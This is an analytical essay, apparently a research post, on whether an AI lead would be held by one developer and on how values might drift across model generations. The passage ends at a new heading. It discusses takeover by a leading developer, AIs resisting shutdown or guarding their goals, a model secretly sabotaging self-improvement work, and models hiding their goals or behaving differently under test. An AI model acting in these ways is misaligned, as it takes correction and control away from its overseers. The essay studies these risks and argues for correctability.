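Ten years of progress in one year would have very different consequences if one developer made it than if the whole industry did. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about which of the two to expect.

### The dispute in 2008

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help to improve one another. It keeps the best improvements to itself and emerges only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well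 as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson applied this to AI by separating a mind's architecture, its basic design, from its content, the knowledge and routines it holds. New York has badly placed roads and pipes, he said, but a better-planned city in the desert would attract few people, because a city's value comes mostly from the many people doing specific things there. If minds are like cities in this way, AI improves mainly by accumulating content, and projects that share content will accumulate it faster than one working alone. Even twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by only about a million, which Hanson considered far too little to overtake the world.

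Yudkowsky thought architecture mattered far more. He argued that chimpanzee brains have almost the same areas as human brains, yet chimpanzees can't do science, which suggests that a small change in design can make an enormous difference. In a follow-up debate in 2011, he guessed that AI needed about ten more insights as important as Judea Pearl's work on causality.

He also thought the gains would stay in one place, because AI programs in 2008 had such different designs that they could not trade what they had learned. Two AIs that saw the same apple would form different concepts of it. An AI could therefore change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with a different design. Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin in a wide variety of styles and then converge on one, after which people can share improvements.

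### How each side has fared

Hanson was right that AI designs would converge. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, so a training method that works for one developer will probably work for another. Yudkowsky was right that separately trained networks store knowledge in incompatible ways, and there is still no simple way to move a skill from Claude's weights to GPT's. But this is less of a barrier than he expected, because one model can learn from another's written answers.

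The transformer looks like a deep insight of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind, though most of the other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested were small. However, Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Yudkowsky's argument requires both a big insight and secrecy, because a developer that can't keep its insight secret won't gain a big lead from it.

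Both were partly right about content. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design, and he had hopes for Cyc, a project that encoded common-sense facts by hand. Pretraining is much closer to what he dismissed than to Cyc. But the raw data is mostly human writing, which fits Hanson's insistence that AI would have to inherit much of what people already know.

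Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson built a forecast around the enormous amount of computing power AI turned out to need. Yudkowsky pictured the first working prototype running on a 2 GHz processor, the speed of an ordinary desktop computer. Hanson came closer, remarking that most AI successes come when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods more intensively.

The need for compute rules out a small project in a basement, but it also keeps most competitors out. Hanson expected the best firm's margin to widen, among other factors, when there are few competitors and when earlier wins pay for the resources that help a firm win again. Both conditions now hold. The industry has therefore become less local than Yudkowsky expected and more concentrated than the broad community of developers Hanson described.

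### The arithmetic of a lead

Effective training compute has been growing about tenfold a year. If developers make s years of ordinary progress in each calendar year, a lead of m months is worth a gap of

10^(s × m/12).

| Lead over the nearest rival | Today's pace (s = 1) | Three years in one (s = 3) | Ten years in one (s = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold | 7-fold |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 5.6-fold | 316-fold |
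| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 32-fold | 100,000-fold |

A three-month lead that is barely noticeable today would become a 316-fold gap if ten years of progress happened in one. The size of the gap depends as much on how quickly rivals copy advances as on the speed of research, and it would be only about 7-fold if they could copy each advance within a month.

The 316-fold figure represents two and a half years of ordinary progress, slightly less than the time METR's time horizons took to grow from four minutes to 27 hours. That is an enormous practical advantage, but Yudkowsky's threshold was a lead worth decades of technological progress. For a three-month lead to be worth twenty years of ordinary AI progress, developers would have to make eighty years of progress in one year. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software has room for only 6 to 16 years of progress. However, an AI that is two and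 a half years ahead might do decades' worth of work in other fields, so the calculation does not settle whether a developer could reach Yudkowsky's threshold.

A ceiling on progress would also make the lead temporary. If the leader stalls after ten years' worth of progress, a rival three months behind on the same path would catch up in three months, unless the leader used that time to stop the rival.

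Leads can also grow or shrink without any copying. In Jones's equation with AI doing the research, the growth rate of a developer's algorithmic efficiency is proportional to

C^λ × A^(λ−β).

Suppose two developers have equal numbers of chips, but one has twice the efficiency. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the leader's efficiency grows 7% faster, so its lead widens. With β = 0.75, the leader's efficiency grows 10% more slowly, because it has already used up more of the easy ideas. A software lead therefore widens by itself only if the return to research is above 1. Having twice as many chips makes a developer's efficiency grow 1.5 times as fast with either value of β. If the return is still below 1, as most of the estimates suggest, a rival's advantage in chips threatens the leader more than the leader's advantage in software threatens the rival.

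### How far behind the followers are

No company is far ahead in public models. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on 28 October 2026, but by 17 November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so their lag behind closed models shows how long an ability takes to reach everyone else. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from when a public closed model first reached a given score to when an open-weight model with the same score became available. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December. Among earlier flagships, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

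The lag depends on the day of measurement, because it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, close to the three months in the table. Epoch AI instead averaged the lag over every day from January to late May 2026 and found that it was four months on its capabilities index. The average for 2023 to October 2025 had been three months. Its test is lenient, since an open model counts as caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of statistical resamplings. If the open model must score higher outright, the lag rises to six months. The average gap was 8 points, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to improve by that much between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

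Open models also tend to look better on public tests than on private ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on those with secret questions. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. The lag in hacking ability is also fairly long. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases the estimate in its title on GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a UK government estimate of four to seven months.

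The choice of benchmarks can change the result even more. According to SemiAnalysis, open models did not catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in early 2023, until Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024. On Raschka's index, the same model was only 71 days behind the frontier.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's task lengths instead. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, a gap of 0.8 doublings. Task lengths for closed models were doubling every 5.5 months, so open models were 4.4 months behind. Task lengths for open models were doubling every 3.9 months, so open models would have caught up in about 11 months if both trends had continued. That now looks unlikely, because METR's newer estimate is that task lengths for the best public models double every 3.6 months.

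The estimates from two to ten months correspond to gaps of 1.5-fold to 7-fold at today's pace. None is close to the kind of lead Yudkowsky described. However, they all measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) gives an example from June, when GLM-5.2 scored 51 points, matching GPT-5.4's score from 3.4 months earlier, while Claude Fable 5 already had 60. The gap would be much larger during rapid acceleration. If a leader made ten years' progress in one year, a follower three months behind and still working at the old pace would need two and a half years to reach the leader's current position.

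### How an advance reaches rivals

The quickest way to copy a model's abilities is distillation, training another model on its outputs. The copier needs enough of the model's answers, but not its weights or training recipe. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In November, Reuters quoted an American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

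Benchmark results give some support to the second view. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. A developer that only copied one of these models would struggle to beat it on so many tests. But Moonshot chose the benchmarks, and a company could combine what it learned from several models.

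People carry methods between companies as well. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and a researcher who changes jobs knows which ideas failed as well as which worked. Published papers reach everyone at once, and rivals can learn something even from an unpublished method if they can see that it works. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, 130 days later and published its method. That is fast for a new approach to training but much slower than the one month that would hold the fast-case gap to 7-fold.

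These channels could narrow when a lead matters most. Companies now withhold much of what they know, including the methods that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. If AI agents make most of a company's discoveries, fewer people will understand those discoveries well enough to take them elsewhere. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers will gain an advantage by continuously training models on feedback from their users. Rivals can't download that feedback, and a developer that only releases weights doesn't see how most people use its models.

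The most important limit on distillation is that the copier must be able to query the model. If a developer keeps its best model for its own researchers, rivals can't distil it.

### Public gaps and internal gaps

Suppose the leader finishes a model and waits H days to release it. A rival finishes an equally good one G days after the leader did and waits h days. Outsiders then see a lag of

G + h − H.

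The real lag between the two companies, G, equals the public lag plus H − h. If the public lag is 64 days, and the leader waited 90 days to release its model (H) while the rival waited 15 (h), the rival is actually 139 days behind. The public lag also shrinks when the leader becomes more cautious about releasing models. A leader that held each model back longer than the last could seem to be losing ground while its internal lead grew.

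Outsiders can't correct for this because they don't know H or h and can't test unreleased models. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI says unreleased models are one reason its estimate may be too low. METR had access inside Anthropic, but measuring the gap between companies' internal models would require the same access to at least two companies at about the same time.

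The gap between what developers have internally and what outsiders can see may be growing. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This suggests that open-weight models are further behind the real frontier than any published figure indicates, but it doesn't show that either company is ahead of the other, since both have such models.

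In a 2008 exchange about secrecy, Hanson pointed out to Yudkowsky that if an intelligence explosion took two years and the AI became visible after one, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping security for two years may be difficult but "is hardly unheard-of". The data centres needed for language models are much harder to hide than a computer in a basement, but outsiders can learn little from their size about how good the models inside them are.

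### Chips and money

A software lead is worth more to a company that also has a large share of the world's AI chips. If its share is f, it matches its rivals' combined effective compute when its software is (1 − f)/f times as efficient as theirs. The table assumes that all its rivals are equally far behind. Because f already accounts for chips, the lead includes only software progress, which has recently multiplied efficiency by about 3.2 a year. In the fast case, software alone produces ten years' progress in one year.

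| Share of the world's AI chips | Software advantage needed | Lead needed at today's pace | Lead needed at ten years in one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19-fold | 31 months | 47 days |
| 10% | 9-fold | 23 months | 35 days |
| 25% | 3-fold | 11 months | 17 days |

At today's pace, even a company with a quarter of the world's chips would need a lead of almost a year to pull far ahead, much longer than the gap between the top companies' public models. In the fast case, a lead of a few weeks would be enough. This is the strongest argument for taking locality seriously, because a company could pull far ahead using only discoveries that its rivals could make themselves a month or two later.

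The calculation uses each company's total share of chips, but a company can't put all its chips into research without cutting off its customers. The second and third companies could also respond by pooling their methods and chips, and the leader would then face one larger project instead of two smaller ones.

A temporary lead can bring a company a larger share of chips, because the best model attracts customers whose payments buy computing power for the next one. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4. According to Interconnects, people still pay for the most intelligent model because each new one makes more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up.

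But this advantage builds slowly. The world's stock of AI chips more than triples every year, so a company must more than triple its own stock just to keep its share. Chip makers and cloud companies sell to several developers, and investors will lend to a promising second-placed company as well as to the leader. In an explosion lasting months, a company would have to rely mostly on chips it already had or could rent quickly, because factories could not produce many more in time. Its share of chips at the start would therefore matter more than its revenue during the explosion.

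### A few laboratories, or one country

Defining "local" as a single developer pulling ahead may be too narrow for some purposes. Mozilla found that on 1 September 2026 the four highest-ranked models on Artificial Analysis's index were closed and the next four were open. A small group of companies could stay within weeks of one another while pulling well ahead of everyone else. Hanson's argument about shared improvements would then hold only within that group.

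If several companies pulled ahead together, people outside the group might be little better off than if one company dominated. Yudkowsky told Hanson that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't race ahead of each other than that AIs as a whole won't race ahead of humans. Having several competing companies would still make a difference, because each could expose or resist another's attempt to seize power, but competition would also give them more reason to hurry.

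If "local" means one country, current evidence suggests a modest American lead. The best public closed models are American, and China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind them when its weights were released. China leads in open-weight models, where Raschka estimates that its best model is about three months ahead of the best American one. The national gap is probably wider than public scores suggest, because Chinese models lag further on private benchmarks and American companies have unreleased models.

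Government policy could also make progress more local. The American government might restrict foreign access to its companies' models, which would cut off distillation, or combine several companies' chips in one project. If three companies each had 10% of the world's chips, their joint project would need software 2.3 times as efficient as everyone else's to match the rest of the world combined, compared with nine times for one of the companies alone.

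### What a large lead would let its owner do

A leading developer could first use its advantage in work that needs only computers, such as speeding up its own research, writing software more cheaply than its competitors and finding security flaws that nobody else knows about. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, so a model much further ahead could presumably do far more. The example also shows that a developer can cause serious harm without being in the lead.

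Controlling the world would take much more than this. Hanson suggested measuring power by total capacity to get things done. There are roughly ten billion people, so a system that could overpower them all would need about ten billion times one person's capacity. Chan and colleagues estimate that a leading developer could run at least millions of AI researchers. If that means one million, the developer is still short by a factor of 10,000. Closing that gap would take four years at the recent rate of progress, or less than five months if ten years of progress happened in one. But counting minds is a crude measure of power. A million fast researchers who cooperate perfectly may achieve more than a much larger number of people who don't, but no number of researchers can do the work of farms, factories and armies just by thinking.

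Yudkowsky's answer to that last problem was molecular nanotechnology. In the 2011 debate he described an AI that solves protein folding, emails a DNA sequence to a laboratory and receives the proteins by courier within 72 hours, as a first step towards building tiny machines. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can now predict the structure of most proteins very accurately, but this hasn't led to molecular nanotechnology, which shows that protein folding was not the only obstacle. It is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do, because AlphaFold can't plan or carry out a research programme.

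A company with a large lead would still depend on electricity, chip suppliers, staff and a government that could seize its data centres. It might persuade or deceive some of these people, and a cyberattack could weaken its rivals, but each open move would give others a reason to unite against it. A lead of only three months would leave the company little time to build the robots and factories it would need to end this dependence. The danger is greater if the company partners with the government, because a state already has an army and police force, and AI could make it less dependent on the people who staff them.

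All these uses of a lead require the model to do what its owner wants. If it pursues something else, the owner's rivals may be too far behind to stop it.

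## Working out whether values would drift from one generation to the next

A model that does what its owner wants can still have a successor that doesn't. Developers train each new model on fresh data, and the current model may write some of that data, grade the answers and help choose the training recipe. Each of these steps can change what the successor pursues.

Small changes in values can add up over generations. If each generation keeps a share F of its predecessor's values, measured as the share of difficult choices it would make the same way, then Fⁿ of the original values remain after n generations.

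| Fidelity per generation | Left after 10 generations | Left after 50 | Generations until half is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 693 |

If each model keeps 99% of its predecessor's values, a tester who gave two consecutive models a thousand choices would find about ten differences. At 99.9%, the tester would find about one. Both pairs would look nearly identical, but after fifty generations the 99% lineage would have lost 39% of its original values and the 99.9% lineage 5%.

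The calculation assumes that every generation loses the same share and that nothing lost comes back. Most arguments about drift are about whether one of these assumptions holds, or about how much a given loss matters.

### How much a small loss matters

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals in detail, along with the standards people use to revise them. His main example of how a single omission could cause this is boredom. A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might have all the right feelings but no concern for what they are about, so it would feel that it was making discoveries and helping friends without doing either. Yudkowsky claims that several different omissions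 would be this bad, but not that every omission would.

Yudkowsky argues that intelligence alone doesn't produce boredom, so a superintelligence without it might not see its absence as a mistake. In his view, most possible minds would explore while exploring helped them find better options, then repeat the best one they had found. A mind that has lost a human value also has nothing left to make it want the value back, which is a reason to treat such losses as permanent.

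Drift does much more damage if every value is essential than if each contributes separately to the worth of the future. Suppose there are twenty essential values, and each independently has a 99.9% chance of surviving a generation. The chance that all twenty survive fifty generations is 37%. If each has a 99% chance, it is about 1 in 23,000. If the worth of the future is instead the sum of twenty separate parts, an average of 95% of it survives at the higher rate and 61% at the lower.

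Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues in *On the fragility of values* that values are fragile mainly when someone tries to define them. An AI with the full set of human values and an unrelated extra goal could still run the world well, provided the extra goal carried little weight. By this reasoning, a successor with an added goal of making paperclips is much less worrying than one that lacks an essential value.

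Language models make Yudkowsky's kind of omission less likely than it seemed in 2009, when a natural worry was that programmers would forget something while writing down an AI's goals. Models learn from text in which people often complain of being bored, so they are less likely to miss that people value avoiding boredom. However, a model can know what people value without pursuing it. Yudkowsky's examples also assume a mind that controls the whole future. If a model lacked a human value but didn't have that power, it would do bad work that people could notice and reject, so the fragility of human values is most dangerous if one developer's AI is far ahead.

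### Whether alignment keeps up with capability

Nate Soares expects most of the loss of alignment to come in a single step, which he calls the "sharp left turn". In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he argues that capabilities generalise better than alignment with people's goals. He expects that at some point an AI will become good at subjects far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, but the good behaviour it learned in training won't carry over.

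The argument depends on a difference between skills and goals. Many different tasks teach an AI the same lessons about accurate thinking, because bad arithmetic gives wrong answers whatever the AI is counting. Nothing comparable corrects its goals, since accurate thinking is useful for almost any goal. Better thinking can also undermine earlier training. Soares imagines a developer that easily trains an AI to let certain characters remove it from video games. Once the AI becomes much more capable, it can work out that being shut down would stop it from achieving its goals. It then stops accepting shutdown, although the skills it learned in the games still work.

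Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and so people evolved hunger and sexual desire. When they became clever enough to understand this, they invented condoms rather than adopting the spread of their genes as their goal.

Soares says that recursive self-improvement is only one way a sharp left turn could happen. If he is right, developers can infer little about the next generation from a long record of high fidelity. If forty generations each kept 99.9% of the previous generation's values and the next kept only 20%, 19% of the original values would remain.

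His claim is hard to test, as he admits. He doesn't count good answers to moral questions as evidence against it, because he expects models to give them before the turn. He might change his mind if AI passed certain levels of capability without a turn, but he can't say in advance which ones. METR's time horizons have grown from four minutes to 27 hours without the collapse he describes. This is slight evidence against his claim, though his prediction concerns AI that could threaten the whole world.

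A comment on Soares's essay questions whether scientific ability and the determined pursuit of goals have to develop together. AI could become superhuman at science well before it pursued goals consistently enough to resist shutdown. By analogy, people learned to use enormous amounts of energy without being able to turn it into useful amounts of matter, even though matter and energy are equivalent.

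In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) rejects the analogy between evolution and AI training. He estimates that a human brain makes at least 1.2 billion small updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. In other animals, nearly all of this learning is lost when the individual dies. Once people could teach their children, passing on even one ten-thousandth of it made culture advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. AI training doesn't waste learning on that scale, so Pope sees no reason to expect an equally sudden jump.

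Pope accepts that AI could still improve quickly by doing AI research, but he expects alignment methods to keep working if it does. He lists eight alignment methods and eleven advances in capability, and predicts no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairs. For example, he expects a different training algorithm to have little effect on how kind a model is. He does expect some problems that ordinary engineering can fix, and he recommends testing randomly chosen pairs. His list contains only advances that people had made by April 2023, so it can't show how well alignment methods would work after advances made by AI.

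Pope is more worried about AI that keeps refining its own training data. Models get their values mostly from data, so training each model on the previous one's output could create feedback loops that lead away from human values. He considers the risk manageable because training a model to act a certain way mainly affects how it acts in similar situations, but he is less sure about the long-term effects. This exception is important because models that learn from their own filtered answers are already in such a loop.

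Pope's account of human history also gives some support to the case for drift. He sees modern people as new brains that learned from different experiences, rather than as something like an AI whose training failed in a new environment. A successor trained from scratch is also a new network that learns from different data, so Pope's comparison suggests that its values could differ considerably from its predecessor's unless developers control that data.

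Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that understanding how something happened is no reason to stop using it as evidence. If it were, hardly any historical comparison would count as evidence. Another review, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people supervise the AI, and reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion. During recursive self-improvement, people may check less of the research as AI does more of it, which would make Pope's optimism harder to justify.

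### Why an AI would protect its goals

An AI might have its own reasons to prevent drift. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this argument in a 2008 lecture, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). An AI with almost any goal has reason to improve its algorithms, because a better algorithm helps it for the rest of its existence. But a slight change to its goals would make it act badly, by its present standards, for just as long. For example, a book-loving AI that let an arsonist change its goals might start burning books. Omohundro therefore expects capable AI to study itself carefully, state its goals explicitly and guard them. The argument applies to any AI that chooses actions by how well they serve its goals, whether or not it has feelings.

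Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls keeping an agent's final goals unchanged "goal-content integrity" and considers it in a sense more fundamental than survival. An AI that can copy itself loses little when one copy is deleted, as long as the others pursue the same goals.

Omohundro and Bostrom both list exceptions to the idea that an AI would keep its goals unchanged. An AI might adopt a goal of retaliating against attackers to deter them, or of keeping its promises so that others will trust it. It might delete part of its goals if storing that part took more resources than it was worth. It might also have goals about its own goals, such as wanting to become compassionate.

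If Omohundro and Bostrom are right, AIs should pass on their goals more faithfully as they become more capable. This would be good only if those goals were good to begin with. An AI with slightly wrong goals would have the same reason to protect them, pass them on and stop its developer from changing them. In the extreme case, which Ord warns about, a single unaligned AI deliberately corrupts all later ones. Developers therefore have to correct an AI's goals before it can protect them.

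Developers can't rely on a flawed AI to correct its own goals as it gets smarter. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that AI will probably change itself once it can. But it argues that these changes need not be ones people would like, just as a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined need not become kinder.

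The argument may not fully apply to current language models. Omohundro describes an AI that can work out its goals and write them down. A language model's goals, as far as it has any, are spread through its weights, and its behaviour can change with the prompt. A model that pursues nothing consistently has little reason to protect its goals. People's goals are often unclear too, and Bostrom notes that people seem happy to let them drift. For example, someone may decide to have a child knowing they will come to value the child in a way they don't yet.

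### Whether an AI would build a successor at all

Even if an AI wants a successor with the same goals, it may not know how to make one. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), law professor Peter Salib argues that such an AI would have good reason not to build a successor, because a more capable one would threaten it in the same way that more capable AI threatens people.

He gives the example of an AI that developers reward for making paper clips. Bending metal earns the reward, so the AI learns to value bending. It then uses the same reward to train a successor, which discovers that casting is more efficient and learns to value casting. The developers would consider this an improvement, but the first AI would see the successor as a rival for its metal. It can't simply copy its own goal into the successor, because that goal is spread across billions of weights it can't interpret. Even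 an exact copy could become a rival if each AI valued only the metal it bent itself.

Training has produced this kind of mistake in real systems. Salib describes an AI rewarded for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, because it had learned to value the keys themselves.

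Salib's prediction depends on whether AI learns to recognise this danger before it learns to align a successor. If it does, it will stop improving itself at some point and work on alignment. If it learns alignment first, it never needs to stop. Salib expects AI to recognise the danger first, because solving alignment requires understanding what could go wrong. He therefore predicts that AI will pause self-improvement at roughly human level, provided it gets to decide.

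*Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively* includes the objection that once models can improve themselves, developers will have them do it, as they have already begun to. A model could refuse or secretly sabotage the work, but developers would then try to replace it with one that cooperated. Salib argues that AIs could jointly resist competitive pressure to improve, because they may cooperate better than people do. Their cooperation wouldn't help, though, if people were choosing which AIs to use.

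An AI could also make some improvements, such as running on faster chips, without much risk to its goals. Salib accepts that this is safer, although he thinks a very large increase in speed could still change an AI's priorities. His argument is therefore a weak reason to expect progress to pause, but a better reason to doubt that an AI could easily preserve its values. It also suggests that values could drift even if neither people nor AI wanted them to.

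### Why proof cannot rule out drift

A mathematical proof that a successor had kept its predecessor's values would rule out drift between the two. The Gödel machine relies on proofs of this general kind, but nobody knows how to produce one for the values of a trained network.

The first obstacle to a proof is that nobody can translate "has the same values" into a condition on billions of weights. A condition on behaviour is easier to write, but there are far too many possible inputs to check individually. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. A proof covering all of them would have to use general structure in the weights, which researchers only partly understand. If the values concern what happens in the world, the proof also needs an accurate model of the world.

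Proof can rule out value drift when a change leaves a model's outputs the same. If an engineer proves that a faster kernel always produces the same output as the old one, switching kernels can't alter how the model responds to a given input. But it can't improve the model's answers either. A smarter successor has to respond differently to some inputs, and a proof would have to show that none of those differences reflected a change in values.

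Even Soares, who thinks AI is very likely to kill everyone, calls pursuing provable safety guarantees "silly". He would call an AI safe if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

Tests can provide statistical evidence of whether values have drifted. If two models make the same choice in each of 3,000 randomly selected cases, a tester can be 95% confident that they agree at least 99.9% of the time on cases of that kind. The result doesn't cover unfamiliar situations, or a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

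### Correcting drift as it builds up

If developers can't prevent every error, the long-run result depends on how well they correct errors. Let D be the total drift. Each generation corrects a share c of the drift it inherits and adds a new error ε:

Dₙ₊₁ = (1 − c)Dₙ + ε.

Drift stops growing when the amount corrected in each generation, cD, equals the amount added, ε, so it settles at ε/c. If each generation adds 1 percentage point of drift and corrects 20% of what has built up, drift settles at 5%. Without correction, it reaches 50% after fifty generations, and the equation sets no limit.

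Christiano thinks AI itself could help correct value drift if it is corrigible, meaning that it lets people fix its mistakes, change its goals and shut it down. An ordinary agent prefers successors that share its own preferences, so any distortion in those preferences persists or grows. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences, even if it doesn't yet share them perfectly. It can help remove its errors without knowing where they are, because it knows that the overseer would want them removed. Christiano calls this a broad "basin of attraction", meaning that systems which start out roughly corrigible tend to become more so. Soares believes there is no comparable tendency towards the goals people want.

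*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) treats the basin as an abstract description of ordinary engineering, in which people test a system, find a problem, understand it and fix it. Corrigibility matters because it stops the AI from interfering with this process. If the basin is nothing more than this, it works only as well as people can find and fix problems. An AI that misunderstands what its overseer wants could also correct itself towards the wrong target.

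Researchers have made some progress on specifying corrigible goals. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) presents a method for making a corrigible version of nearly any goal without reducing performance. Developers would still have to make sure that a model learned the goal.

Max Harms proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, because even a goal such as making the world good gives it a reason to resist shutdown. In an October 2025 interview with Wilbin, he noted that almost nobody had tested this idea in practice. The safety of such an AI would also depend on who controlled it.

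An AI could also stop accepting correction once its values drift far enough. If the threshold were 10% drift, a line of models whose drift settled at 5% would stay correctable, but one heading for 18% would not.

The speed of self-improvement affects how far values drift if correction takes human time. Suppose each generation adds 1% drift, and people can correct 20% of the accumulated drift per year. If generations come faster, people have less time to correct each one, so more drift accumulates.

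| Generations per year | Share corrected per generation | Where drift would settle | When it passes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | Never |
| 4 | 5.4% | 18% | After about 3.5 years |
| 12 | 1.8% | 54% | After about 11 months |

The table is based on the assumption that each generation adds the same error, however quickly it arrives. If a monthly generation made only a twelfth of the change that a yearly one does, it might add only a twelfth of the error, and drift would settle at about 4.5%. The danger comes from fitting more change into a year. If ten years' worth of full-sized generations arrived in one year while people kept checking at their old pace, drift would rise towards about 45%.

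Developers could also use AI to speed up correction. If correction and research both became ten times faster, drift would still settle at 5%. But the AI doing the checking might have inherited the same errors as the AI it was checking, so the outcome depends heavily on whether Christiano is right about corrigibility.

The equation also treats all errors alike. Errors in random directions would partly cancel, so fifty uncorrected errors of 1% would typically add up to about 7% instead of 50%. Errors with a common cause wouldn't cancel, so if training always slightly rewarded models for flattering users, for example, each generation could become more flattering than the last.

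Some errors are also harder to find than others. Suppose testers can't detect a tenth of the error each generation adds. The detectable part would settle at 4.5%, but the undetectable part would keep growing and overtake it after about 45 generations. An AI that deliberately hid its goals would make this worse, and a sharp left turn could add more error in one generation than all the earlier ones combined. The total error also doesn't show which values have changed, which matters a great deal if Yudkowsky is right that human value is fragile.

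### What "human-compatible" could mean

Human values change across generations too. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson says that people eagerly change their values about work, family, death and international relations. He says these changes typically end a fight between factions, and the winners tell stories about why everyone should be happy with the result. He asks how far anyone should trust those stories.

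According to Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, one of Yudkowsky and Soares's core arguments is that knowing evolution or training produced a mind tells you little about what it will want in different circumstances. If so, nobody can be sure what their own descendants will want either, since those descendants will live in very different circumstances.

*Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* accepts that value drift isn't unique to AI, but replies that this doesn't make it acceptable, since earlier people wouldn't have endorsed the way human values drifted. AI also makes the problem more urgent because everything changes faster. Fifty human generations of 25 years take 1,250 years, while fifty AI generations of three months would take 12.5 years. Even if AI passed on its values as faithfully as people do, one person could live through as much drift as humans undergo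 in a millennium.

Requiring AI to keep today's human values forever would be too strict, because the same rule in 1700 would have preserved widespread acceptance of slavery. Requiring only that each generation find the next one acceptable would be too lenient, because a line of models could change by 1% at a time, with everyone accepting each step, and still end up with goals that nobody at the start would have accepted.

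Yudkowsky's standard falls between these. He does not object to a future full of strange beings with incomprehensible projects, as long as people's own standards for improvement guided the changes that led there. Hanson's examples suggest that human history often fails this test, because the winners of a fight may decide which values survive. Wei Dai asks in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* whether human values have a basin like the one Christiano describes. Nobody has shown that they do, but if they do, AI that started with roughly human values might improve them through reflection.

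A more practical standard is that people can see how a model's goals are changing, object to the changes and reverse them. This allows values to change without requiring anyone to define the ideal ones. Drift would become unacceptable once people could no longer undo it, even if the new goals still looked harmless. However, models might persuade the people who rely on them for advice to approve of the new goals.

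## Testing for value drift in today's language models

Experiments on current models give some idea of how much error each generation might add and how much of it people or AI could correct. None tests a series of models that each train the next, so they only show what can change in a single step or within a single agent.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

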